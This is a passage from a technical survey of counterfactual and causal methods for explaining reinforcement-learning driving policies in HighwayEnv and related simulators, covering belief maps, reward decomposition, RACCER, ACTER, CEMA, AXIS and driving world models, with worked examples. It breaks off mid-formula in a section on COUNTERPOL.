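Suppose the Q-value of LEFT is 2.0, with γ = 0.9 and no time limit. One future that fits is the steady overtaking from the earlier calculation, with 0.2 per step at 25 m/s. Another is a gamble, in which the car has a 60 per cent chance of holding 30 m/s in the left lane for good and a 40 per cent chance of crashing at once, which costs 1 and ends the episode. One can see the difference by counting how often each situation occurs, with later steps discounted as usual:

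| Future | Left lane at 25 m/s | Left lane at 30 m/s | Collision | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady overtaking | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 |
| Gamble | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0 |

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) make the same point in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with a small decision problem in which two different routes both earn a reward of 2. They conclude that no method can recover the expected future once training is over, but their proof shows only that the value alone does not determine the future. Someone who also has the policy and a simulator can run the policy to see what happens, but cannot recover the mix of outcomes that produced the Q-values during training.

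Their solution is to record the counts during training. A belief map, H(s, a), holds the expected discounted number of visits to every state and action after taking action a in state s. Each row of the table above is a tiny belief map. Whenever Q-learning updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Here s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in that state, and α sets the size of each update. The rule for Q-values is the same except that the reward replaces 1(s, a). If both tables start at zero, multiplying each entry in the map by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. The sum and the Q-value are both zero at the start, and each update keeps them equal because it applies the same arithmetic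 to both tables.

A belief map can therefore show what a policy learned to expect even when the expectation is wrong. One agent in the paper learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of stored experience and stopped drawing cards too early. Its map gave too much weight to going bust, which explains why it stopped early. Simulating the game forward would have shown the true odds. In a taxi game, comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two equally good routes.

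The method does not yet suit driving. Yau and colleagues tested it on blackjack, a taxi game and balancing a pole on a cart. For the pole task, they divided the possible states into 162 groups. The HighwayEnv observation has 25 entries, and dividing each into only three ranges would give about 850 billion groups. A neural network can approximate the map, but it starts from random numbers instead of zeros, so the map no longer matches the Q-values exactly. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a short list of human concepts instead of states. For driving, these might include "close behind another car" or "collision".

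### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

Reward decomposition keeps less information than a belief map but scales much better. If the reward is a sum of parts, the Q-value is also a sum of parts:

Q(s, a) = Q_speed(s, a) + Q_lane(s, a) + Q_collision(s, a)

Amitai and colleagues credit Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues with proposing, in 2019, to explain a policy's choices by splitting the reward into parts. The network has shared lower layers and a separate output, or head, for each part of the reward. In HighwayEnv, each head produces five numbers, one for each action. The policy adds the heads' numbers for each action and picks the action with the highest total. A bar chart then shows how much each part of the reward contributes to the totals for the fact and the foil.

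In the lane-change example, one car moves left and holds 30 m/s, while the other stays in its lane and slows to 20 m/s. For simplicity, both reach their final speed and lane in the first step. Over seven steps with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁶ = 5.22. The first car earns 0.4 per step for speed and nothing for its lane, while the second earns 0.033 per step for its lane and nothing for speed.

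| Part of the reward | LEFT, then hold 30 m/s | SLOWER, then stay behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.09 | 0 | +2.09 |
| Lane | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.09 | 0.17 | about +1.9 |

LEFT scores 2.09 higher on the speed part and 0.17 lower on the lane part. These numbers compare two plans, whereas a trained network would split the Q-values. For the policy that brakes for a second and then overtakes at 25 m/s, with no time limit, LEFT would score only 0.38 higher on the speed part and 0.03 lower on the lane part.

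The collision row is zero because the example assumes that the lane change is safe. Now suppose that moving left causes a collision on the first step with probability p, and that the collision costs 1 and ends the episode. The value of LEFT becomes

2.09 × (1 − p) − 1 × p

This stays above 0.17 until p reaches about 62 per cent. A policy that maximised this reward perfectly would therefore move left rather than stay behind, even if it crashed six times out of ten. The fault is in the reward, so more training would not fix it. With the other weights unchanged, the collision penalty would have to be about 190 before staying behind became the better choice at a 1 per cent risk of collision.

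The decomposition shows the problem. At a collision risk of 30 per cent, the speed part of LEFT is still 1.46, while the collision part is only −0.30. However, the collision bar understates the effect of a crash, because a crash also ends the episode and so cuts the speed part from 2.09 to 1.46. About two-thirds of the total reduction caused by crashes appears in the speed bar.

HighwayEnv's default rescaling reduces the fault by lowering the threshold from 62 to about 26 per cent, which is still far higher than passengers would accept.

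An engineer can only see this if the collision penalty has its own head. Amitai and colleagues gave their networks three heads, for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. The policies also received a penalty of 3 for colliding, but it had no separate bar, which limits what such a chart can show about safety. The heads are also learned estimates, so if a network underestimates the risk of a crash, the collision bar will be too small.

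Participants in the COViz studies identified the policies' priorities best when they had both the bars and the COViz videos. The two methods complement each other because the bars do not show which car or gap the reward depends on, and the videos do not show why one future is worth more than another.

### Searching for a reachable alternative

Forcing a single action tests only one alternative future. *RACCER* searches many sequences of actions for a state in which the policy would choose the foil. For the lane change, it might find that if the ego vehicle kept its lane and speed for two more seconds, a car would fill the gap on the left and the policy would brake. The result is a counterfactual state, like those produced by editing the scene, but it includes the sequence of actions that leads to it from the present situation.

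The search scores each sequence with a weighted sum of three measures: how many actions it takes, how likely the policy would be to choose those actions itself, and how often the policy ends up choosing the foil when the simulator repeats the sequence with different random events. The paper calls the second measure "fidelity", which here refers only to the likelihood of the actions.

To find a good sequence, the method builds a tree from the current state, in which each branch is an action. In every round, the search picks a promising state at the edge of the tree, tries all the available actions there, scores the results and passes the scores back towards the root. It favours branches that have scored well but also tries those it has explored less. After 300 rounds, it returns the best state in which the policy chooses the foil.

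The likelihood measure is somewhat arbitrary for policies that always pick the action with the highest Q-value. The method converts Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the Q-value. If the only options were LEFT and SLOWER, with Q-values of 2.0 and 1.65, LEFT would have a probability of 59 per cent, although the policy would choose it every time. Multiplying all rewards by ten would leave the policy's choices unchanged but raise that probability to 97 per cent.

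The method sometimes finds no answer, which can be informative. In a grid world where the agent hunts a dragon, the method failed to answer 123 of 500 questions, and in 80 of those cases a well-trained agent would never have a reason to choose the foil.

The original paper tested only small grid worlds. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) applied the idea to a three-lane version of HighwayEnv. The driving policy was a DQN rewarded for speed and for avoiding collisions, but not for lane position. The tree search took about an hour per explanation there, so the thesis introduces two faster versions. Both use an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a population of action sequences, combines and alters them at random, and keeps the best. RACCER-Advance starts from the present state and searches up to five actions ahead. RACCER-Rewind returns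 to the state five actions earlier and searches for a different history that would have led the policy to choose the foil.

| Method | Questions answered | Average length of change | Foil chosen under new random events | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 1.5 actions | 81% | 497 s |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 1.1 actions | 80% | 452 s |
| GANterfactual-RL | 65.6% | Not measured | Not measured | Under 0.001 s |

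GANterfactual-RL, the image-translation method from the previous section, generates explanations quickly, but only after hours of training. The counterfactual states it generates may also be unreachable. In two small grid worlds, Gajcin found a route to them in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and the highway has too many possible states to run the same check.

The thesis rates every highway explanation from all three methods as realistic, but the test only required every number in the observation to be between 0 and 1, so a scene with two cars in the same place would pass. The RACCER versions avoid such scenes anyway because they only visit states that the simulator produces.

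Eight minutes per question is acceptable when investigating a crash, but too slow for answering a passenger. Simulation takes most of that time. Simulating ten actions takes about 0.6 seconds in HighwayEnv and about 0.0001 seconds in the simplest grid world.

### Finding actions that would have prevented a crash

An investigator may care more about how the car could have avoided a collision than about why the policy chose an action. In *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), the user first defines failure, such as a collision. The method then goes back five steps from the failure and looks for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided it.

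A sequence is valid only if it prevents the failure when the simulator replays the episode with the same random events. An evolutionary search looks for valid sequences that change few actions, change recent actions rather than older ones, and still work when the random events differ. These aims can conflict. Braking one step earlier might prevent the crash in this episode, while braking two steps earlier might prevent it in nearly all similar ones. The search therefore returns several sequences with different trade-offs.

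The researchers ran a DQN policy in HighwayEnv for 1,000 episodes, of which 247 ended in a crash. They compared their method with five simpler ones. Each of these picks a single important moment, by its own rule, and tries other actions there:

| How the method picks the moment to change | Crashes with a solution | Success under new random events |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search (ACTER) | 89% | 85% |
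| Policy least certain of its choice | 53% | 75% |
| State value at a local peak | 44% | 76% |
| Largest gap between best and worst Q-value | 23% | 66% |
| Local low point in reward | 20% | 61% |
| Policy most certain of its choice | 15% | 62% |

The second row suggests that many of the crashes followed a moment when the Q-values of the actions were close together. Changing a single action at such a moment avoided about half of the crashes. The last column is harder to interpret because each method's average covers only the crashes it solved.

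The comparison also makes the evolutionary search look more necessary than it is. With five steps and five possible actions, there are only 20 ways to change one action and 160 ways to change two. Trying all 180 would test fewer sequences than the search, which runs for five generations with a population of 50. An exhaustive check would also guarantee finding the smallest change, and ACTER's solutions changed only 1.5 actions on average. The search becomes worthwhile with longer histories or more possible actions.

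ACTER explains the outcome of a policy's actions but not why the policy chose them. For example, it can show that braking two seconds earlier would have prevented the crash. The new sequence may consist of actions the policy would never choose, because ACTER leaves out the likelihood measure that RACCER uses. The researchers ran a user study to test whether such sequences help people diagnose a faulty policy.

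### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would *not* have altered the decision. An example is "Even if the car ahead had been 10 m closer, the policy would not have braked." This might reassure or alarm a passenger, and it shows how firmly the policy avoids the foil, which here is braking.

Gajcin's thesis introduces SGRL, which adapts the evolutionary search to find such cases. SGRL accepts any state in which the policy does not choose the foil. If the question is why the car moved left rather than braking, a state in which the policy speeds up instead of moving left also counts. Because this condition is loose, the search also looks for states that are close in time, fit the policy's usual behaviour and follow an unexpected event. The unexpected event matters because an "even if" explanation is informative only when the listener would have expected the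 change to make a difference.

On the highway, SGRL found semifactuals for every question, averaging more than seven each. S-GEN, a method that Gajcin adapted from ordinary classifiers, found at least one for 73 per cent of questions. Full coverage is unsurprising under such a loose condition, since in most states a policy with five actions will choose something other than the foil. Both versions of SGRL scored zero for unexpected events on the highway, compared with more than 0.8 in a grid world with slippery ice. The highway explanations therefore met the formal definition but lacked the surprise that was supposed to make them useful. SGRL also took more than 11 minutes per question, compared with one to three minutes for S-GEN.

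### Continuous steering and acceleration

All the highway results above depend on a small set of discrete actions. A real car can turn its wheel by any angle and brake with any force, so the second-best action in the COViz sense, the one with the next-highest Q-value, would be almost identical to the best. Gajcin suggests asking for a range of actions instead, such as any braking above a certain force, but tests only discrete actions.

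AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that handles continuous actions by training a second policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. This policy is rewarded for a better outcome and penalized for departing from the original sequence of actions. Once trained, it can propose alternatives for many episodes without a new search for each one. The user can also fix the action in certain states. In the paper's diabetes example, the patient must receive a set dose of insulin whenever blood glucose falls below a threshold, and the method adjusts only the other doses. A driving version could require full braking whenever a pedestrian is within a certain distance.

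The researchers tested the method on simulated diabetes patients and on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land upright. AIhub reports that the method found a better alternative in more than 50 to 80 per cent of test cases. Neither task includes other agents that react to the policy's actions. In traffic, even a slightly gentler turn by the ego vehicle can change how the next driver behaves, which may lead to a very different future.

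## Changing the other road users: which of them caused the manoeuvre?

Forcing the ego vehicle to brake shows what braking would have led to, but not which of the surrounding cars made it move left. Finding that out requires changing what the other cars do and checking whether the ego vehicle still changes lanes. Even a few cars can speed up, slow down or turn off in so many combinations that trying them by hand is impractical, so researchers either sample the combinations at random or use a program to choose which ones to try.

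### CEMA

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, took the random approach. Their method, CEMA, produces answers to a passenger's questions. In one of their scenarios, another vehicle cuts in front of the ego vehicle and slows down to turn off, and the ego vehicle moves left. CEMA's answer to "why?" is that changing lanes will shorten the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why it is faster, the answer is that the other vehicle will be slower. One answer gives a goal and the other a cause in the scene, and CEMA computes them separately:

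1. Describe the queried action, such as "change lane to the left", in a form the program can recognise. The researchers wrote these descriptions by hand.
2. Roll the recorded scene back to a moment before the action began.
3. Simulate the scene forward K times (the paper uses K = 100). Each time, draw a destination and a path for every other vehicle from a model that predicts them.
4. For each simulated world, note whether the queried action occurs and what reward the ego vehicle collects, split into components such as time to the goal and collisions.
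5. To find causes in the scene, describe each vehicle's behaviour with yes-or-no features, and work out which features best predict whether the action occurs.
6. To find goals, take the average reward in the worlds with the action and subtract the average in the worlds without it, one component at a time.

A grammar program then turns the top-ranked results into English sentences.

Here is a small version for the lane-change example, with eight invented worlds instead of 100. We roll the scene back three seconds and let the other cars behave differently. The ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s unless it gets stuck behind the slower car and brakes to 20 m/s. The last two columns give the reward per second once it has settled.

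| World | Car ahead is slower | Car alongside on the left | Right-hand car brakes | Ego moves LEFT | Speed reward | Lane reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 | 0.033 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | 0.2 | 0.033 |
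| 8 | no | yes | no | no | 0.2 | 0.033 |

For two yes-or-no columns, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a counts the worlds with both the feature and the action, b those with only the feature, c those with only the action, and d those with neither. For the slower car ahead, a = 3, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 4, so φ = 12/√240 = 0.77. A car alongside on the left scores −0.45, because it prevents the lane change, and the right-hand car's braking scores −0.07. The slower car ahead is therefore the main cause. CEMA itself fits a logistic regression to all the features at once and ranks them by weight, but the idea is the same.

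CEMA's published list of features covers whether vehicles accelerate, stop or turn, and whether they are faster or slower than the ego vehicle. It doesn't cover where they are, so CEMA could only indirectly represent the free left lane, which is the reason for choosing LEFT rather than SLOWER.

The same table is a poor guide to goals. Rewards average 0.2 for speed and 0 for lane in the worlds with the lane change, and 0.16 and 0.033 in the five without it. Moving left therefore seems to gain only 0.04 in speed reward and lose almost as much in lane reward. The speed gain looks small because four of the five worlds without the lane change had no slower car to get stuck behind.

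CEMA avoids this distortion by rolling back to different moments for causes in the scene and for goals. For causes in the scene, it goes back to the start of the ego vehicle's previous action, which gives the other vehicles time to behave differently. For goals, it goes back only to just before the lane change, when the car ahead is already slow. Staying behind that car then earns no speed reward, and the gain from moving left rises from 0.04 to 0.2.

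### Why correlation, and when it misleads

CEMA takes its ranking rule from a theory about how people pick one cause out of many. According to the counterfactual effect size model, which Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, tested in four new experiments, people imagine several ways that an event could have gone. They then judge that C caused E if the two are strongly correlated across those possibilities. The imagined possibilities are both likely and close to what really happened. The chance of imagining that a variable X has the value x is

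s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × Pr(x)

where δ(x) is 1 if X really had that value and 0 otherwise, Pr(x) is the ordinary probability of the value, and s sets how closely people stick to the facts.

In the paper's example, Alice wins a game by drawing a green ball from one box, where 1 ball in 10 is green, and a blue ball from another, where 4 in 10 are blue. With s = 0.5, people would imagine the green ball in 55 per cent of possibilities and the blue ball in 70 per cent. The correlation with winning is then 0.72 for green and 0.52 for blue, so the rarer event gets more credit. For the same reason, people say lightning caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen in the air.

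This theory covers only which causes people mention, and even there it is incomplete. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues asked 47 students about mouse hormones that influence one another. Models built on the theory fitted the answers fairly well, but none predicted the full range of judgements.

A more serious problem for driving is that CEMA uses correlation to measure causal strength. Quillien and Lucas equate the two only when nothing influences both the cause and the effect, and in traffic something often does. Their full model changes the cause directly, under many different background conditions, and measures how much the effect changes.

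Suppose a car behind the ego vehicle slows down in worlds 1 to 4, where the car ahead is slow. The two cars would have identical columns in the table, so both would have a correlation of 0.77 and no regression could separate their effects. But the HighJax observation includes only vehicles ahead, so the car behind cannot have caused the policy to move left.

An effect of the manoeuvre can even rank above its cause. If a van in the left lane brakes every time the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it, the van's braking correlates perfectly with the lane change. CEMA splits each simulated world at the moment the queried action starts, which shows that the braking came afterwards, but it also looks for causes in the part after the split. This makes some sense for a planner that predicts where other vehicles will go, because a later event can stand in for the prediction that prompted the manoeuvre.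 It is harder to justify for a policy that makes no explicit predictions.

### What the tests covered

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenarios: the lane change described above, two junctions and a roundabout. The causes it identified matched expert explanations in all four, and survey participants rated its explanations about as highly as human-written ones. The expert explanations came from the team that designed the planner, which included two of CEMA's authors, so the match shows that CEMA recovers the reasons its makers expected.

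CEMA still ranked the same causes at the top when the lane-change scenario was expanded to as many as 20 vehicles, which produced 180 features. The experiment kept the ego vehicle's actions the same as before, so most of the extra vehicles did not affect its manoeuvre. The result shows that CEMA can ignore irrelevant cars, but separating the effects of several cars that influence one another is harder.

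CEMA also needed few simulations. The researchers repeated the analysis with between 5 and 100 worlds, drawing 50 samples of each size, and found the right causes even in small samples. Finally, they made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour less accurate by smoothing the probabilities:

new probability = (old probability + α) / (1 + dα)

Here d is the number of options. If a vehicle has three possible paths with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the usual setting of α = 0.1 changes them to 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. At the highest setting, α = 31.62, each path has a probability of about a third. The importance of each cause barely changed. However, this test distorts only the probabilities of the predicted paths. The planner predicts at most three paths per vehicle, and smoothing cannot add a path that a real driver takes but the planner did not predict.

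None of these tests involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The ego vehicle ran IGP2, a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search. It predicts the other vehicles' goals and paths, simulates sequences of manoeuvres, and picks the one with the best expected reward. When CEMA reports that a lane change saves time, it describes a comparison the planner made. A learned policy makes no such comparison when it acts, so the same explanation would correctly describe the effect of the lane change but might not give the reason the policy chose it.

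Gyevnar and colleagues expect the method to work with any system that can be simulated forward, and they list trained reinforcement learning policies among the suitable models. Applying it to the HighwayEnv policy would require a separate model that gives the other drivers varied but realistic behaviour, which IGP2 supplies as part of its planning. It would also require code that recognises a manoeuvre in a stream of small actions, and a record of each reward component. If the policy has a memory, the rollback must restore that too, as Wei and colleagues do.

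The goal calculation also needs worlds without the lane change for comparison. If the rollback stops just before the lane change, a policy that always picks its highest-rated action will repeat it in every world, because the observation is the same each time. Someone would have to force the alternative action (the foil), as COViz does.

### AXIS: letting a language model choose the experiments

A person investigating the lane change would not simulate 100 random worlds. They would take out the car ahead and see what happened. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, automate this with a method called AXIS, in which a language model questions the simulator. It can use four kinds of query:

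| Query | What the simulator does | Example for the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | Adds a vehicle with a given start and destination | Would it still move left with a car alongside? |
| REMOVE | Takes a vehicle out from the start | Would it still move left without the car ahead? |
| WHATIF | Makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time | What if the car ahead had sped up? |
| WHAT | Reports a vehicle's state or action at a given time | How fast was the car ahead going? |

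AXIS first turns the recording into text, which can include the road layout, each vehicle's positions and speeds, and named manoeuvres with their start and end times. The language model receives this text with the user's question. In each round, the model writes one query, the simulator runs it, AXIS turns the new trajectories and rewards into text, and the model drafts an explanation. After ten rounds, or earlier if the model signals that it has finished, it writes a final explanation from everything it has collected. The models used about five rounds on average.

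REMOVE and WHATIF change a possible cause directly, so they can settle the case that correlation could not. The ego vehicle still moves left when the simulator removes the car behind, but stays in its lane when the simulator removes the car ahead. In the scenario where another vehicle cuts in, an explanation written by the language model DeepSeek-R1 cites as evidence that the ego vehicle stayed in its lane both when the simulator prevented the other vehicle's manoeuvre and when it removed that vehicle.

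Removing cars one at a time can miss a cause when another car would have prompted the same manoeuvre. Suppose two slow cars drive one behind the other in the ego vehicle's lane. Removing either one leaves the other in the way, so the ego vehicle still moves left and neither car appears to matter. CEMA would simulate some worlds in which both cars speed up, so it could attribute the manoeuvre partly to each car.

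AXIS also depends on how well the language model chooses and uses its queries. Models with up to 7 billion parameters just copied text from the prompt into their queries. A larger model, Llama 3.3-70B, sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle late in the process and based its next explanation on that result alone. DeepSeek-V3 rarely used REMOVE and WHATIF and wrote the least accurate explanations. Gyevnár and colleagues take this as evidence that those queries matter, but DeepSeek-V3's explanations were also the least accurate when it had no simulator, so the model itself may be the reason.

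The AXIS tests covered ten scenarios with up to five vehicles, including two with irrational drivers and three with vehicles hidden from view. AXIS needs less than CEMA because it only has to override a vehicle's actions and continue the simulation from there, which most multi-agent training environments allow. However, the vehicles in the experiments again ran tree-search planners.

### How the simulated drivers behave

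Like the rollouts in the previous section, both methods are only as realistic as the simulated drivers, and many simulators use very simple ones.

The simplest approach is to replay recorded traffic, so that each car follows its original path whatever the ego vehicle does. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, found that replay inflates the overall collision rate but undercounts the collisions that the ego vehicle causes. Some of the extra crashes happen when the ego vehicle brakes where the original car did not, and the replayed car behind drives into it. That simulation might lead to the explanation that the policy moved left because braking would have caused a rear-end crash, although a real driver behind would probably have slowed down. In AETHER, cars follow their recorded paths until something blocks them, then brake, and later return to their original timing.

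That braking comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from the gap and relative speed to the vehicle in front. *nuPlan-R* (2025) points out that IDM drivers respond only to the vehicle in front and so react late in complex traffic. In the lane-change example, an IDM driver in the left lane would ignore the ego vehicle as it edged over and respond only once it was directly ahead. The paper replaces these drivers with learned ones that also respond to the vehicles around them.

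Chen and colleagues use a cruder model to score alternative actions during training. In it, nearby vehicles briefly continue as they were, then ease off and brake. No driver in the model speeds up to close a gap, so it can't be used to show that the car stayed in lane because of such a driver.

Even with a good model of drivers, alternative runs need to start from the same situation to be comparable. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) recorded 13 futures for each of 606 decision points in CARLA. In one, an expert program drives as normal. In the other 12, the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right for 2.5 seconds, at one of three strengths, before the expert takes over again. CARLA replayed each route from the beginning instead of restoring a saved state, so small differences could build up before the decision. The researchers kept 7,878 of 24,116 attempted runs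 after checking for these differences and other faults, but they still do not claim that the differences between futures are exact causal effects.

### World models and the episode that really happened

A recording from a real road has no saved state to restore. A driving world model seems to offer a way round this. This neural network learns from recorded drives to generate future video for a given sequence of ego actions. The user gives it the video up to the decision, specifies braking instead of a lane change, and watches the video it generates. The papers on two such models, Vista and Drive-WM, describe this as counterfactual prediction, and Waymo has presented its own world model in a similar way.

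Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that this procedure answers a different question from the investigator's. Suppose the recording shows a red car coming out of a side street just after the decision. The investigator wants to know what would have happened with that red car there if the ego vehicle had accelerated. The world model receives only the video from before the red car appeared, so it may generate a future without it.

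World models used in the usual way skip the first step of Pearl's procedure, abduction, which infers the hidden state of the world from everything observed, including what happened afterwards. If H is the shared history, F⁺ is the recording of what came next, a′ is the alternative action and w is the hidden state of the world, the two predictions are

usual: p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

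counterfactual: p(Y | H, F⁺, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw

where Y is the video under the alternative action. They differ only in the evidence used to infer w. If the history alone gives a 20 per cent chance that a car is about to emerge, a perfect world model will show one in 20 per cent of its videos. The counterfactual should show it every time, because it did emerge.

To measure the gap, Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases in CARLA, in which a vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes. CARLA runs each case three times: as it happened, with the ego vehicle accelerating or braking instead, and with that same change but without the other vehicle's manoeuvre. The score compares a generated video with the last two. It is 1 for a video that matches the true counterfactual, 0 for one that matches the version without the event, and 0.5 for one that is equally similar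 to both. Two image networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, measured the similarity:

| World model | Usual method, DINOv2 | Usual method, CLIP | With later evidence, DINOv2 | With later evidence, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

With the usual method, the videos resembled the world in which the event never happened more than they resembled the true counterfactual. Even a perfect model could not predict a car that the history gave no sign of, so this result does not mean that the models are bad.

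The right-hand columns show the results of a simple fix that needs no retraining. It estimates the distance to every pixel in the later recording, turns the pixels into coloured points in space, and redraws them from where the camera would have been. The world model then fills in whatever the real camera never recorded. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the redrawn pixels, which score 0.65 to 0.68 before the world model fills the gaps.

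The DINOv2 score is only a loose test of whether a video shows the right episode. It was still 0.62 to 0.64 when the researchers used pixels from a different case with a similar event. LPIPS, the measure of visual difference used for edited images, distinguished the two cases more clearly, at about 0.56 for pixels from the wrong case and 0.23 to 0.26 for pixels from the right one.

The benchmark uses scripted vehicles and covers only the first second after the decision, when real drivers would hardly have begun to react. Over longer periods, copying what other road users really did becomes a source of error, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down keeps walking.

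Other world models are designed to generate road users that do react. *BirdDreams* (2026) reports that an earlier model, OmniDreams, copied the other vehicles' movements from the recording even when the ego vehicle did something new. The new model generates their responses, and participants preferred its videos because the surrounding vehicles behaved more realistically. *ReactDrive* (2026) reports a similar preference. Viewers can judge whether a driver's reaction looks natural, but not whether the driver in the recording would have reacted that way, which an investigator needs to know when asking whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

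## Changing the reward, the policy or the training record

The methods described so far keep the trained policy fixed and vary the situation around it. They can show that the ego vehicle moves left because the car ahead is slow, but not why training produced a policy that overtakes slow cars rather than follows them. Explaining that requires examining what shaped the policy, whether the reward, the network's weights or the experience it learned from.

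### Drivers trained on different rewards

One way to find out what a part of the reward does is to change its weight, train a second policy and compare the two. However, the policies can drive differently for other reasons, for instance because one never learned the task properly. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate differences in preference from differences in ability.

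In their task, the ego vehicle starts in the middle lane of three and has to merge into the right lane, where another car drives at a constant speed. The reward is 1,000 for merging and −1,000 for crashing, plus a weighted sum of five terms, including progress along the road. A DQN trained with no weight on progress learns to slow down and merge behind the other car, but with enough weight it learns to speed up and merge in front.

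The method runs policy A and checks at every step whether policy B would choose the same action. Where they disagree, it runs each policy separately for ten steps, records the two end states, and then returns to A's original path. It attributes a disagreement to preference only if three conditions hold:

1. Both policies are confident. The method turns each policy's Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, and the average of the two highest probabilities must exceed 0.8.
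2. Both policies give the present state a similar value, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Each policy gives its own end state a similar value, again within 0.1.

The third condition is meant to detect incompetence. If the expected return after ten steps is high for A and low for B, B has probably driven badly.

Gajcin and colleagues compared policies trained with four different weights on progress with three others: a cautious policy with no weight on progress, a policy trained on the same reward, and one that had only a tenth of the training. The table gives the number of disagreements in 1,000 episodes:

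| Weight on progress | Against cautious policy | Of these, due to preference | Against same reward | Against poorly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 2,691 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 2,006 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

None of the disagreements in the last two columns met the three conditions. The zero in the first row also makes sense because a policy with a weight of 1 still merges behind the other car.

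The fourth column shows that two policies trained on the same reward disagreed about as often as two trained on different rewards. So if a policy retrained with less weight on speed stays in its lane where the original moved left, the new weight may not be the reason. Training another policy on the original reward would show how much two runs differ when the reward is unchanged.

The confidence condition is less strict than it looks. A softmax over five values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed about 0.40, so the method must apply the softmax to the unscaled Q-values. The best action then passes the 0.8 threshold if it leads four equal alternatives by 2.8, which is very small compared with a reward of 1,000.

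The method produces an explanation by comparing the end states one feature at a time and listing the features that differ significantly. For the cautious policy, it lists smaller positions across and along the road, a smaller heading, a lower speed and a larger steering angle. This is correct, but it leaves out the other car, so the reader has to work out that the cautious policy merges behind it.

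### Learned rewards and sources of influence

Some reward functions have no weights to adjust because a neural network has learned them from human demonstrations. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert) explains such a function by showing two short drives from the same starting state with the average reward for each. In the paper's illustration, a car that goes straight receives 4 and one that swerves receives 2. A viewer might conclude that the function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, and would need more pairs to tell which.

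The method looks for pairs that differ clearly in reward but little in behaviour. Wehner and colleagues tested it in a grid world where the agent rescues people from a burning building. They used a second neural network in place of a human viewer, and after 800 pairs the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards was at most 0.60. They did not test the method on driving.

Alabdulkarim, Mansi and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent's reward as it is but train an extra network, an influence predictor, for each source of reward. Each predictor learns from the agent's experience as if its own source were the only one:

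U(s, a) = |r| + γ × max U(s′, a′)

where r is the reward from that source and the maximum is over the next actions a′. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the method averages the predictors' values along both routes. It might answer that the other route passes close to the stairs. Unlike reward decomposition, this leaves the policy's own network unchanged.

The maximum would cause problems in traffic because a collision predictor would value each state as if the car would steer towards the nearest crash from then on. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1, a state from which the car could crash on the fourth step would have a value of 0.73, even if the policy would never drive that way. On a busy road, nearly every state would score highly. The method has so far been tried only in a grid world, where dangerous objects don't move and are easy to avoid.

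### The smallest change to a policy

Instead of changing the reward and training again, one can start from the finished policy and look for the smallest adjustment that changes how well it performs. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, call their method COUNTERPOL. The user names a target return, which can be higher or lower than the present one, and the method searches for the policy π that minimises

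|J(π) − R| + k × KL(π₀ ‖ π)

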